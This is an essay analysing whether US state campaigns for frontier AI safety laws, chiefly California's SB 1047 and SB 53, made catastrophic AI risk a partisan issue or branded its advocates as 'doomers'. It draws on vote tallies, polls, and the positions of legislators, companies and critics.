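# Partisan and reputational costs of state-level AI safety campaigns

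## The state campaigns and the case against them

Since 2024, advocates worried about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence have campaigned for US state laws. Catastrophic risk is the danger that AI causes harm on a very large scale, for example through a biological weapon, a major cyberattack or loss of human control. The advocates have won laws in California, New York and Illinois, all controlled by Democrats. Critics, including some who support the cause, say the campaigns have made a previously nonpartisan concern look Democratic and coastal. They also say the campaigns have helped opponents dismiss it as the talk of "doomers", a disparaging word for people who think advanced AI may cause human extinction or a comparable disaster.

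### What the bills ask for, and why the states

The bills apply to frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable AI models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the usual cutoff as more than 10^26 computing operations in training and at least $500 million in yearly revenue.

A covered company has to write a safety plan that sets out which severe harms a model could contribute to, how the company tests for them, what it will do if a test goes badly, and how it protects the model from theft. The company publishes the plan, with trade secrets redacted if necessary, and usually reviews it every year. It must also report serious incidents to the state. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Most of the bills also forbid the company to punish employees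 who report dangers to the authorities, though CSIS notes that New York's legislators removed this protection from their final text.

These demands are modest. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the Illinois law, described its main gap to Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*: the outside auditor checks whether a company followed its own plan, and a company could fully follow a poor plan. CSIS found that across the states, the heaviest proposals failed and the ones that became law stayed close to what the leading companies already did.

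Advocates went to the states because Congress had not acted. A House task force of 24 members, split evenly between the parties, delivered 66 findings and 85 recommendations in December 2024, according to a summary by Center Forward (2026), a group that promotes bipartisan policy. No law on frontier developers followed. Mary Edly-Allen, the Illinois bill's Senate sponsor, said at the signing, "We are not willing to wait for Congress to act." Governor Gavin Newsom gave the same reason in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), citing "inaction by Congress".

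Laws in California, New York and Illinois could also come close to setting a national rule, which advocates hoped for and their opponents most resented. According to Newsom's order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California. Dougherty reports an estimate by Illinois lawmakers that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market with about 20% of the population. A developer that has written a safety plan for California has little reason to do without one in Texas.

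The record so far is short. Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on September 29, 2024 (Governor of California, 2024), and signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025 (Winshell, 2025, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025 (Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*), and signed its final text on March 27, 2026. Utah's HB 286 stalled in the state House in early 2026 and never got a final vote (Utah Public Radio, 2026). Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. In September 2026, Newsom signed a California law that sets up certification for independent bodies to review AI models for safety risks. Michigan's HB 4668 and Massachusetts's S. 2630 were still pending when CSIS finished its comparison in June 2026.

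### The charge

In its strongest form, the charge is that a Democratic legislator in a Democratic state sponsors a bill on catastrophic risk, a Democratic governor signs it, and both present it as a stand against Washington. Together they send a party cue, a signal from a party's leaders about where its supporters should stand. Some of these cues are obvious. Newsom signed a batch of AI bills on September 30, 2026, most of them about work and consumer protection. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), the Governor of California's press release, quotes him as saying, "Super intelligence is clearly not coming from the White House".

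In response, a Republican-controlled House committee held a hearing titled "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" In his testimony, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation."

Hardly anyone reads AI bills, so voters follow their politicians. Hearing that California Democrats want a bill is enough to make a Republican wary of it. By now people associate the policy with one party, and members of the other resist it whatever it contains. The last step is in Congress, where most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate and then the president's signature, so one party can rarely legislate alone. The Republicans whose votes would have made the difference now have a reason to withhold them.

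How much partisanship matters depends on how much law one thinks the danger calls for. Partisanship seldom blocks every measure on an issue. Gun control has divided the parties for decades, yet large numbers of voters in both still favor keeping guns from people under domestic-violence restraining orders. Someone who thinks published safety plans are nearly enough can therefore tolerate a good deal of partisanship. It is a much greater risk for someone who thinks the government will one day have to stop a training run, because that would need broad and lasting consent.

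The claim about voters rests on a large body of political science. People with little time for a subject use their party as a shortcut to an opinion. They may move toward what their own leaders favor or away from what the other side's leaders favor. The case against the campaigns depends mainly on the second reaction, and the best-known example of it is climate change.

According to AI Impacts' *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship*, climate policy was still bipartisan in the Reagan years. The administration was open to action, although it had cut a new climate research center. Al Gore, then a young Democratic congressman, led hearings against the cuts. He later became vice president, a presidential candidate and the most famous climate campaigner in the country.

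Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, tested whether Democrats like Gore had made Republicans more skeptical about climate change. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate skepticism, yearly from 1986 to 2014 and quarterly from 2001 to 2014. They used software to track news coverage over the same period, including the positions of party leaders. Skepticism moved with cues from politicians, especially Democrats, both among Republican supporters and in the public at large. Because something else could have driven both trends, they also ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans recruited online, which also pointed to party cues as a cause.

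This is about as close a precedent as critics of the state campaigns could find. They agree that the Democrats who spoke up for climate science were right about the danger, yet speaking up still alienated Republicans. But the comparison is loose in one respect, because the climate cues came from nationally known politicians on the evening news for decades, while a state senator in Sacramento reaches very few voters in Ohio. If the state campaigns did harm in their first two years, it was more likely through politicians, donors and staff, who do follow Sacramento, than through voters. Harm of that kind could occur without any shift in the polls, which makes the charge harder to refute and also harder to prove.

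Party cues also have limits. Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, found that people rely less on their party's position when they get clear information about a policy, according to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party*. Urging people to think harder made no measurable difference. A bill that is easy to explain may therefore survive a label that would defeat a vaguer bill, provided somebody explains it.

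### Two replies

One reply accepts the partisan label but denies that it is a disaster. Plenty of American policy has come from one party pushing hard for it. A party can give a cause money, staff, volunteers and a place on the agenda. It can pass laws when it has a majority, and in opposition it can still use committees, agencies and friendly states. People can easily agree with an idea that offends nobody and still ignore it. On this view, neutrality is worth having, but not if it means giving up a bill.

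The three state laws are good evidence for this reply at the state level, but passing lasting laws in Congress is harder. Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the largest US climate law, without any Republican votes. In 2025 Republicans, also voting alone, cut back many of its clean-energy tax credits. Both parties used a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but covers only taxes and spending, so safety rules for AI developers would not easily qualify. A party that adopts AI safety can probably pass laws in the states it controls, but a federal law would still need votes from the other party, and without them it might not last.

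The second reply is that the label, if there is one, came from somewhere else, and the timing gives this some support. CSIS describes the Trump administration as steering AI policy toward deregulation "from the outset" of the president's second term, in January 2025. By then the state campaigns had produced one prominent bill, SB 1047, which a Democratic governor had vetoed. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety was a much larger Democratic target, and the Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal it. Still, the quarrel over SB 1047 had been loud in the same Silicon Valley circles from which the new president drew advisers, so the timing does not rule out some contribution from the state campaigns.

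Other state laws may have contributed. The White House cites what it calls "woke" laws in Democratic states to defend preemption, the overriding of state laws by a federal law or order on the same subject. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) gives the RAISE Act and Colorado's AI Act as examples. Colorado's law deals with discrimination by automated systems, not catastrophes. If Republicans in Washington do not distinguish between the two kinds of law, advocates for laws on catastrophic risk may be harmed by the reputation of laws on discrimination.

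Illinois is the hardest case for the critics to explain. It had Democratic sponsors, a Democratic governor and plenty of rhetoric against Washington, so if the critics were right, the vote should have split along party lines. Dougherty reports that the House passed the bill unanimously and that only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. Michigan's frontier bill has a Republican sponsor, Representative Sarah Lightner (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the right-leaning think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point". These examples don't show what Republicans in Congress will do, and Illinois Republicans had an easy vote, since OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the bill and it was almost certain to pass. Even so, if the partisan label were strong enough to block a federal law, more than five of them should have voted against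 the bill.

### How to judge a case

Critics of the campaigns conflate two kinds of damage. A *party cost* is support that a policy loses among one party's politicians or voters because they associate it with the other party. A *reputational cost* is credibility that advocates lose with any audience because opponents successfully portray them as cranks or as a front for business interests. Either can occur without the other. Newsom's veto of SB 1047, for example, was not a party cost, because he and the bill's author are both Democrats. A party cost should appear as a gap in support between Republicans and Democrats, while a reputational cost should reduce support in both parties.

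Four questions help to separate them in each campaign:

1. How did each party vote? Roll calls are the hardest evidence there is, though a lopsided vote in a safe state says less than a close one.
2. What did opponents call the advocates? "Doomer" attacks their judgment and "Californian" attacks their politics.
3. What did the campaign gain? A defeat can still leave something behind. In September 2026 Newsom told state agencies to draft rules that included a "kill switch", a means of shutting an AI model down, and Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, traced the idea to the bill he had vetoed two years before.
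4. What carried over to Washington? The charge is about a federal law in the end, and a quarrel that stayed in Albany is no evidence for it.

The answers can mislead, because at least four other things could have divided the parties over AI in the same years. The most obvious is President Trump's position. A Republican legislator who drops an AI bill may be obeying the White House and have no opinion of California. *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), a single sentence from the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, calls a bill in a Republican state "unfixable". Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) describes the same slowdown in Florida, where the stalled bills would have stopped AI systems from using customers' names and likenesses without consent. Nobody had tied those bills to doomers, and the state's Republican governor,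 Ron DeSantis, championed them.

Industry money is another possible explanation. AI companies and their investors spend heavily on lobbying and elections, and a politician may turn against a bill to please donors, then cite California as the reason. This spending can also backfire if voters discount their party's line once they suspect a lobby paid for it.

Data centers and jobs are different because they stir up voters who may never have heard of catastrophic risk. People near a planned data center worry about their electricity bills, and office workers worry about being replaced. Newsom has spoken of resentment of AI driving future elections, and in May 2026, the Miami Herald reported, he ordered state agencies to prepare for mass job losses. A poll that asks whether the government should regulate AI more will pick up all of these concerns. If Republicans and Democrats answer differently,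 they may be disagreeing about electricity bills or layoffs, which have very little to do with a safety plan filed in Sacramento.

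## California's SB 1047 and the "doomer" label, 2024

Few of those other pressures existed during the first big state campaign, over California's SB 1047. In the summer of 2024, Donald Trump was out of office and data centers were not yet much of an election issue. AI companies were already lobbying hard, but otherwise the campaign is a fairly close test of how much political and reputational damage campaigning on catastrophic risk does by itself.

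### The bill and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which means helping to write it and lobbying for it. SB 1047 had three such sponsors: the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit run by the researcher Dan Hendrycks; Encode Justice, which began as a group of teenagers worried about AI; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group. The last of these contributed the bill's proposal for a state computing cluster for academics, according to Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander.

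The final text covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and passed a computing threshold adapted from President Biden's executive order. It also covered versions of those models made with more than $10 million of further training. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) lists the duties of developers, who had to take "reasonable care" to keep a model from causing or enabling a "critical harm", such as a biological or nuclear weapon, mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Fortune (2024) puts the threshold for property damage at $500 million. Developers had to test for such harms before using or releasing a model, publish a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, and keep the ability to shut down every copy under their control. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to verify their customers' identities. These requirements went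 well beyond most of what states later passed.

The final bill also did much less than Wiener had first proposed. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists ten amended versions between March and August. In August Wiener gave up a planned state division for frontier models and accepted a nine-member board. The bill lost its criminal penalties for perjury, and "reasonable care" replaced the stricter "reasonable assurance". KQED, San Francisco's public radio station, reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) adds that a developer could still be liable for an imminent threat to public safety. Wiener told KQED that the changes were meant largely to improve the bill's chances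 with lawmakers and Governor Gavin Newsom during a budget deficit.

Newsom vetoed the bill anyway on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it judged models by their size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where companies used a model and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He argued that rules should rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. But he accepted much of the advocates' case. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve", and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing.

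Supporters of the bill did not believe Newsom's reasons for the veto. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that nobody had been asking for rules on small models, which opponents had feared and supporters had promised not to impose. It suspected that donors had influenced him, above all the investor Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to the campaign against Newsom's 2021 recall and had apparently lobbied against the bill. This is plausible, but it is the losing side's guess about his motive.

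### How the parties voted

The official record is the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), which gives the vote of August 28 as 48 to 16. The journal prints names without parties. Sorting the names by party gives this:

| Assembly members | For | Against | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats (62) | 46 | 7 | 9 |
| Republicans (17) | 2 | 9 | 6 |

(Early reports had other totals, such as Fortune's 41 to 9 and the 48 to 15 in CalMatters (2024), because California legislators can add or change a vote after the roll closes.)

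Nine of the eleven Republicans who voted opposed SB 1047, and 46 of the 53 Democrats supported it. But Republicans in Sacramento vote against a lot of regulation, and other votes that afternoon give some idea of what is normal. Fifteen Republicans and one Democrat voted against a bill on tenants' deposits. Eight Republicans and no Democrats voted against a bill on election deepfakes, which was not associated with human extinction. By that standard, SB 1047 lost about as many Republicans as one would expect for a Democratic bill regulating business, and rather more Democrats.

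The Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1 on May 21. LegiScan's *Votes* shows seven senators not voting. The amended bill returned to the Senate on August 29 and passed 30 to 9. Democrats held 31 of the 40 seats by then and Republicans nine, so the vote may have split almost entirely along party lines, but a tally without names can't confirm that. Senator Scott Wiener's office called it bipartisan in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

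Opposition grew over the summer even as the bill got weaker. Republicans had mostly abstained in the spring and early summer. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) shows five Democrats on a Senate committee voting for the bill in May and the two Republicans not voting. Open States also shows that the three Republicans on an Assembly committee, Joe Patterson, Diane Dixon and Joshua Hoover, did not vote in June. All three voted no on the Assembly floor in August.

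This is the best evidence in the record for a partisan cost, but it is weak. The best-known new opponents that summer were Democrats, which makes it less likely that those Republicans were recoiling from a Democratic cause. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House, called the bill "more harmful than helpful", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Newsom against it with Ro Khanna and six other Democratic members of Congress. A Republican assemblyman, Devon Mathis, spoke for the bill: "You have to put guardrails." Mathis had a conservative record on such issues and voted against the deepfake bill the same day.

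Elon Musk endorsed SB 1047 in August, a month after endorsing Trump. Astral Codex Ten enthusiastically welcomed his support because Silicon Valley opponents had been presenting the bill as the work of "nanny-state Democrats", a description that clearly did not fit Musk. Its comment shows that opponents were already trying to attach a party label to the bill in 2024, though the label did not stick very well to a bill that Pelosi opposed and Musk supported. There is a case for calling the bill either partisan or bipartisan. LegiScan files it as a "partisan bill" because all four legislators who sponsored it were Democrats, while Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, call it bipartisan.

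### "Doomer"

In the 2000s, "doomer" referred to people who expected the world to run short of oil and civilization to collapse. Around 2018, it became the name of an internet cartoon of a gloomy young man in a knit cap. By 2023, supporters of fast AI development were using it for people such as the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone.

*The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, an August 2024 post in the newsletter From the New World, is a good example of how opponents used the "doomer" label against SB 1047. It attributes the bill to the "baseless, non-empirical concerns of unscientific Doomer billionaires" who believe in "human extinction" and pay the salaries of the Center for AI Safety. It calls the bill "a microcosm of Doomer influence".

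The "doomer" label had some basis in fact. The Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, and in 2023 it had published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It had also received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy was the largest donor in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and time can do the most good. Many of the movement's members rank AI catastrophe among the most important problems. Opponents could honestly have mentioned all of this, since voters are entitled to know who pays for a lobbying campaign.

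The "doomer" label implied that the donors' fear was a kind of delusion, so the evidence for it wasn't worth examining, and that the bill existed to serve them. Neither accusation follows from the funding. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the extinction statement too, and OpenAI and Google opposed the bill. Donors and the people they paid were also not the only ones talking about extinction. The official analysis for the June hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), opens with a letter from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, who list "human extinction" among the possible results of losing control of AI. It probably didn't help the advocates that their most dramatic worry came first, when the bill's own list of harms was about weapons, deaths, infrastructure and property.

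Opponents also attacked Hendrycks personally over his stake in Gray Swan, an AI safety company. He gave up the stake, and says he had also turned down $20 million of equity in Musk's company xAI, which he advised on safety. This was a decent answer to the suspicion that he stood to profit, but it did not address the complaint about donors, whose influence does not depend on anyone getting rich.

Other opponents called the bill a plot by the big AI companies to shut out competitors, an accusation that is hard to reconcile with the first. Astral Codex Ten noted with some pleasure that OpenAI, Google and Meta had come out against the bill, but added that the accusation persisted anyway.

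These criticisms attacked the advocates' judgment and motives and had little to do with political party. They could appeal equally to a libertarian investor and a Democratic congresswoman from Silicon Valley. Any damage they did was therefore a reputational cost.

### The objections that didn't need the label

Most prominent opponents of SB 1047 never called anyone a doomer. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that the bill would "stifle innovation" and "shackle open-source development". She was worried about open models, which anyone can download, run and modify. If the original developer has to be able to shut a model down, she reasoned, others will hesitate to build on it, and universities, which depend on free models, will suffer most.

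Wiener had already limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control, which excluded copies on other people's computers. That answered the plainest version of the objection but didn't settle who would be blamed for misuse. If a stranger altered a published model and used it to cause a disaster, the developer might still have to show that releasing it had been reasonable, and a cautious legal department could decide against releasing anything. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, accepted that open models carry this kind of risk but drew the opposite conclusion, that developers should take care before release because nobody can recall a model once it is public.

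Congresswoman Lofgren objected on broader grounds. She saw "little evidentiary basis" for the bill, thought its thresholds were arbitrary, and considered the science of AI safety too immature to write into law. She also complained that the bill addressed hypothetical dangers and ignored present ones such as misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs. Wiener replied that other bills dealt with those. Lofgren also thought Washington should handle nuclear and biological dangers, and OpenAI made the same point about federal responsibility. Wiener partly agreed and said he would welcome a strong federal law overriding SB 1047, though no such law was imminent.

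The serious objection and the insult are most alike on evidence, since both hold that the danger is unproven. But better science could answer Lofgren's objection, and a test showing that a model could help to build a weapon ought to have swayed her. A person who has decided that the advocates are cranks will dismiss the same test. From the New World conflated the two positions. It quoted Lofgren's objections in full, then offered to state openly what she had "implied far more carefully", which was the line about doomer billionaires. The passage it quoted does not mention donors or anyone's mental state.

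CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked Newsom for the veto while calling efforts to promote AI safety "critical". Khanna, Lofgren and their colleagues warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or keep their models out of California. Astral Codex Ten tried to check such warnings against the stock market. The day before the veto, a prediction market gave the bill a one-in-three chance of becoming law, so the veto should have raised AI share prices if investors thought the bill would be ruinous. Four large AI stocks rose by about 0.5%, the same as the Nasdaq index. This is evidence against the most extreme forecasts, but the test would miss a small or slow effect, and it doesn't cover university labs or companies that aren't publicly traded.

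It is unclear whether the "doomer" label helped defeat SB 1047, because industry opposition could evidently defeat an AI bill without it. In the same session, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat, proposed a bill unrelated to doomer concerns that would have outlawed discriminatory uses of AI in housing, finance, insurance and health care. OpenAI had hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring. It lobbied against the bill along with Google, Meta and Microsoft, KQED reported, and Bauer-Kahan withdrew the bill after a Senate committee narrowed it to employment.

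The veto message supports the same conclusion. In it, Newsom demanded evidence, much as Lofgren had. On the day of the veto he announced a group of AI advisers, with Li listed first. (Li had also founded an AI company with money from Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that campaigned hardest against the bill. A post on Astral Codex Ten complained that neither Pelosi nor the members of Congress who cited Li had mentioned this. Each side looked into the other's finances that year.) The message does not mention donors, cults or cranks. Newsom may have heard such things privately from people in the industry, and politicians do not usually write down that they found a bill's backers embarrassing, but the visible opposition is enough to explain the veto.

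The "doomer" label may have mattered more in the Silicon Valley circles where Trump later found advisers. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz announced their support for Trump in July 2024.

### What the advocates got for it

Kohler judged that no other state effort on AI had generated as much discussion and controversy as SB 1047. A wire story carried by ABC News, *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*, said the bill could pave the way for national rules. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for work on deep learning, both supported it. Bengio called it "a bare minimum for effective regulation". Their support made the case for the bill look less like the cause of a few donors, at least to people who had not already made up their minds.

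Hollywood's support was a more mixed blessing. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, wrote to the governor in support of the bill, and Encode Justice recruited more than a hundred of the union's members. Astral Codex Ten conceded that the union's letter read as if it would back almost any law against AI, since its real concern was companies copying actors' voices and taking their jobs, though a later open letter from people in show business dealt more directly with catastrophe. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposed the bill and later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, wrote that some of the actors dismissed catastrophic risk altogether and signed because they disliked AI. A powerful union's support is useful in Sacramento but much less so with the Republicans whose votes a federal law would need.

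The bill's opponents produced a poll with wording so hostile that Astral Codex Ten parodied it as asking whether people supported a "HORRIBLE BILL" that would create a "GIANT BUREAUCRACY". Supporters responded with a poll whose question had been agreed on by people on both sides. In that poll, Californians favored the bill by 62% to 25%, with strong support among Republicans as well as Democrats. Both polls came from people with a stake in the result, but joint wording removes the most common way to bias a poll, which is to slant the question. The support may still have been weak, because most respondents must have been hearing about the bill for the first time, and an opinion formed while answering a survey may not outlast the first attack ad. At that point, though, there was no sign that ordinary Republicans saw the policy as a Democratic one.

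The endorsement that probably counted most with specialists came from Anthropic, one of the companies the bill would regulate, and it was lukewarm. In July Anthropic refused to support the bill without amendments, asking for fewer "rigid, ambiguous, or burdensome rules", KQED reported. Wiener adopted some of its suggestions. In late August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill was much improved and that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs", according to TechYes. Anthropic also told the state that its work with experts on biological weapons and cyberattacks pointed to a potential for serious misuse within perhaps one to three years. Critics could not easily call a frontier developer a crank for saying, with visible reluctance, that the risk was real and the law tolerable, but they could more easily accuse it of wanting rules its smaller rivals couldn't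 afford. People who already believed big companies were plotting to use the bill that way could cite Anthropic's position as further evidence.

### Two accounts of the defeat

On the day of the veto, the bill's sponsors responded in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action called the decision a setback for responsible AI development around the world, and claimed that the bill had brought AI safety to the forefront of a national movement. In a gloomier statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener said that companies building an extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", and that voluntary promises from industry rarely worked out well for the public.

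Astral Codex Ten, drawing on anonymous sources in the campaign, gave a franker account. It said the campaigners lost because the investors opposing them had been building political influence for decades, while the AI safety movement had barely existed that long. But they had put their warning on the record, forced their opponents to go on the record too, and learned, to their surprise, that most Californians agreed with them. They had also made friends on the left. Socialists had long suspected that people who warned of AI catastrophe were really advertising the product, but the blog said the fight had shown "that AI doomers are willing to stand up to Big Tech". The socialist magazines *Jacobin* and *Current Affairs* had covered the bill sympathetically. The blog's use of "doomers" is half-joking, but it suggests that the label had not frightened the people it was aimed at.

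Ball saw the same events as a warning. He considered members of the AI safety movement generally friendly to technology and skeptical of heavy state control. But after the veto, some of them were talking about allying with unions and campaigners against misinformation to support a much bigger bill. Ball thought this might work, but that it would turn AI safety into "just another generic left-wing cause".

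This is an early version of the party-label charge, made by a critic who wished the advocates well. Ball worried more about the allies they might choose next than about anything SB 1047 had already done. That makes the actors and the socialist magazines hard to count as a gain or a loss, because they repaired the advocates' bad reputation with the left but threatened to give them one with people like Ball.

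Ball advised the advocates to split the bill up and pursue one piece at a time, such as transparency, whistleblower protections or audits. Astral Codex Ten replied that the advocates had already weakened the bill and the big companies had ignored every concession, so Ball needed to show that anyone who had opposed SB 1047 would accept something weaker. Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, accepted a weaker bill a year later when he signed SB 53, Wiener's successor bill, which kept the published safety plans and whistleblower protections but left out the shutdown requirement.

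## California's SB 53 and the White House attack on Anthropic, 2025

The advisers Newsom named on the day of the veto became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, led it with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Their final report, published in June 2025, endorsed no bill. The group took "trust but verify" as its principle, meaning that companies should disclose how they manage severe risks, report serious incidents, and let employees raise alarms without losing their jobs. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025), shows that much of Wiener's second bill came from the group.

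The group also assessed the evidence, which Lofgren and Newsom had both considered inadequate in 2024. It called the evidence for some risks, including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, "unclear but growing". Wiener's office dropped "unclear" and kept "growing" when it summarized the report for legislators. Even with "unclear" included, the finding was a gain for the advocates, because a panel picked by Newsom and co-led by a leading opponent of SB 1047 had now listed loss of control among the risks worth preparing for.

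### From liability to transparency

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 with only two parts of the old bill, the whistleblower protections and the public computing cluster. In July, once he had the report, he added requirements for safety plans and incident reports.

Unlike SB 1047, which would have let California sue a developer for failing to take reasonable care with a dangerous model, SB 53 sets no standard of care. A large developer breaks the law by failing to publish its safety plan or reports, making a statement the law forbids, or not following its own plan. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full set of duties.

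Companies must plan for catastrophic risks, which the Senate analysis describes as events causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, even before those models reach customers. That duty matters to people who worry about loss of control, since a company may run its most capable systems in-house first. The final bill omits the shutdown requirement, the state board, and the annual outside audit that an earlier draft, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required from 2030. Assembly staff called the result "very light-touch" and "much narrower than its predecessor" in the California Legislature's *SB 53*.

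The sponsors also changed slightly. Economic Security California Action and Encode, formerly Encode Justice, stayed on, but the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety, a favorite target of the "doomer" attacks. The bill's ties to the AI safety movement were still clear from its list of supporters, which included the Existential Risk Observatory and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit best known for demanding a pause in AI development, alongside labor unions and the California Democratic Party.

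On September 8, four days before the Assembly voted, Anthropic became the first large AI company to back SB 53, KQED reported. Anthropic (2025) said it would have preferred a federal law, but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". It praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It also wanted, among other things, more detail from developers about their tests and a power for regulators to update the rules. Anthropic had been much less positive about SB 1047.

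Newsom signed the bill on September 29. The announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025), presented it as a way to "boost innovation" as well as protect the public.

### How the parties voted

The California State Assembly's journal gives the vote of September 12 as 59 to 7. (The Senate analysis has an early count of 45 to 7.) Sorting the names by party, as for SB 1047, gives this comparison:

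| Assembly members | For | Against | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, SB 1047 (2024) | 46 | 7 | 9 |
| Democrats, SB 53 (2025) | 55 | 0 | 5 |
| Republicans, SB 1047 (2024) | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Republicans, SB 53 (2025) | 4 | 7 | 9 |

Wiener's narrower bill, SB 53, won more votes in both parties than SB 1047 had. No Democrats voted against it, and Republican support rose from two members to four. The narrower bill repaired the advocates' standing with skeptical Democrats, but the gap between the parties, which is the sign of a partisan cost, hardly changed. Among members who cast a vote, Democrats were 69 percentage points more likely than Republicans to support SB 1047 and 64 points more likely to support SB 53.

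Some Republicans did come to support SB 53. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2025) records that Dixon, by then vice chair of the privacy committee, voted for it on September 11, and she did so again on the floor. She was one of three Republicans who had turned against SB 1047 in the summer of 2024. Of the other two, Patterson did not vote and Hoover voted no again. Wiener's name on the bill was evidently not enough to unite Republicans against it, although all 20 of them opposed his transportation bill that same evening.

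The Senate votes are less helpful to the advocates. On May 28 the Senate passed SB 53 by 37 to 0, with all ten Republicans in favor, based on a comparison of the roll call with the party list at Open States. When the bill came back from the Assembly on September 13, the vote was 29 to 8. The California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025) does not list names, but only three senators had missed the May vote, so at least five of the eight switched from yes to no. Most of them were probably Republicans.

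Republican senators probably turned against SB 53 between May and September because the bill had changed. In May it protected whistleblowers and planned a computing cluster, and legislative staff had recorded no opposition when the first committee considered it. By September it included reporting duties and fines, and eight business groups opposed it. The senators seem to have objected more to regulation of business than to Wiener's partisan criticism of the Trump administration. They had supported the bill in May even though Wiener's office had told the first committee that the new federal administration was "shredding the guardrails". The September analysis omitted that remark, but they still voted against the bill.

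### Sacks and Clark

So far this was an argument among Californians. It reached the White House two weeks after the signing, by way of an essay.

On October 13, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", originally a speech, in his newsletter, *Import AI 431* (Clark, 2025). He discussed "situational awareness", meaning signs that an AI system recognizes itself and its situation. He did not think it mattered whether such a system was really conscious. He was frightened because something complicated was happening inside it that nobody could fully explain or predict. He said he was "deeply afraid" and called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", a line quoted in Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. His remedies were much milder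 than his language; according to 404 Media, he wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X the next day that "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Pietsch (2025) reported both statements the same day in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

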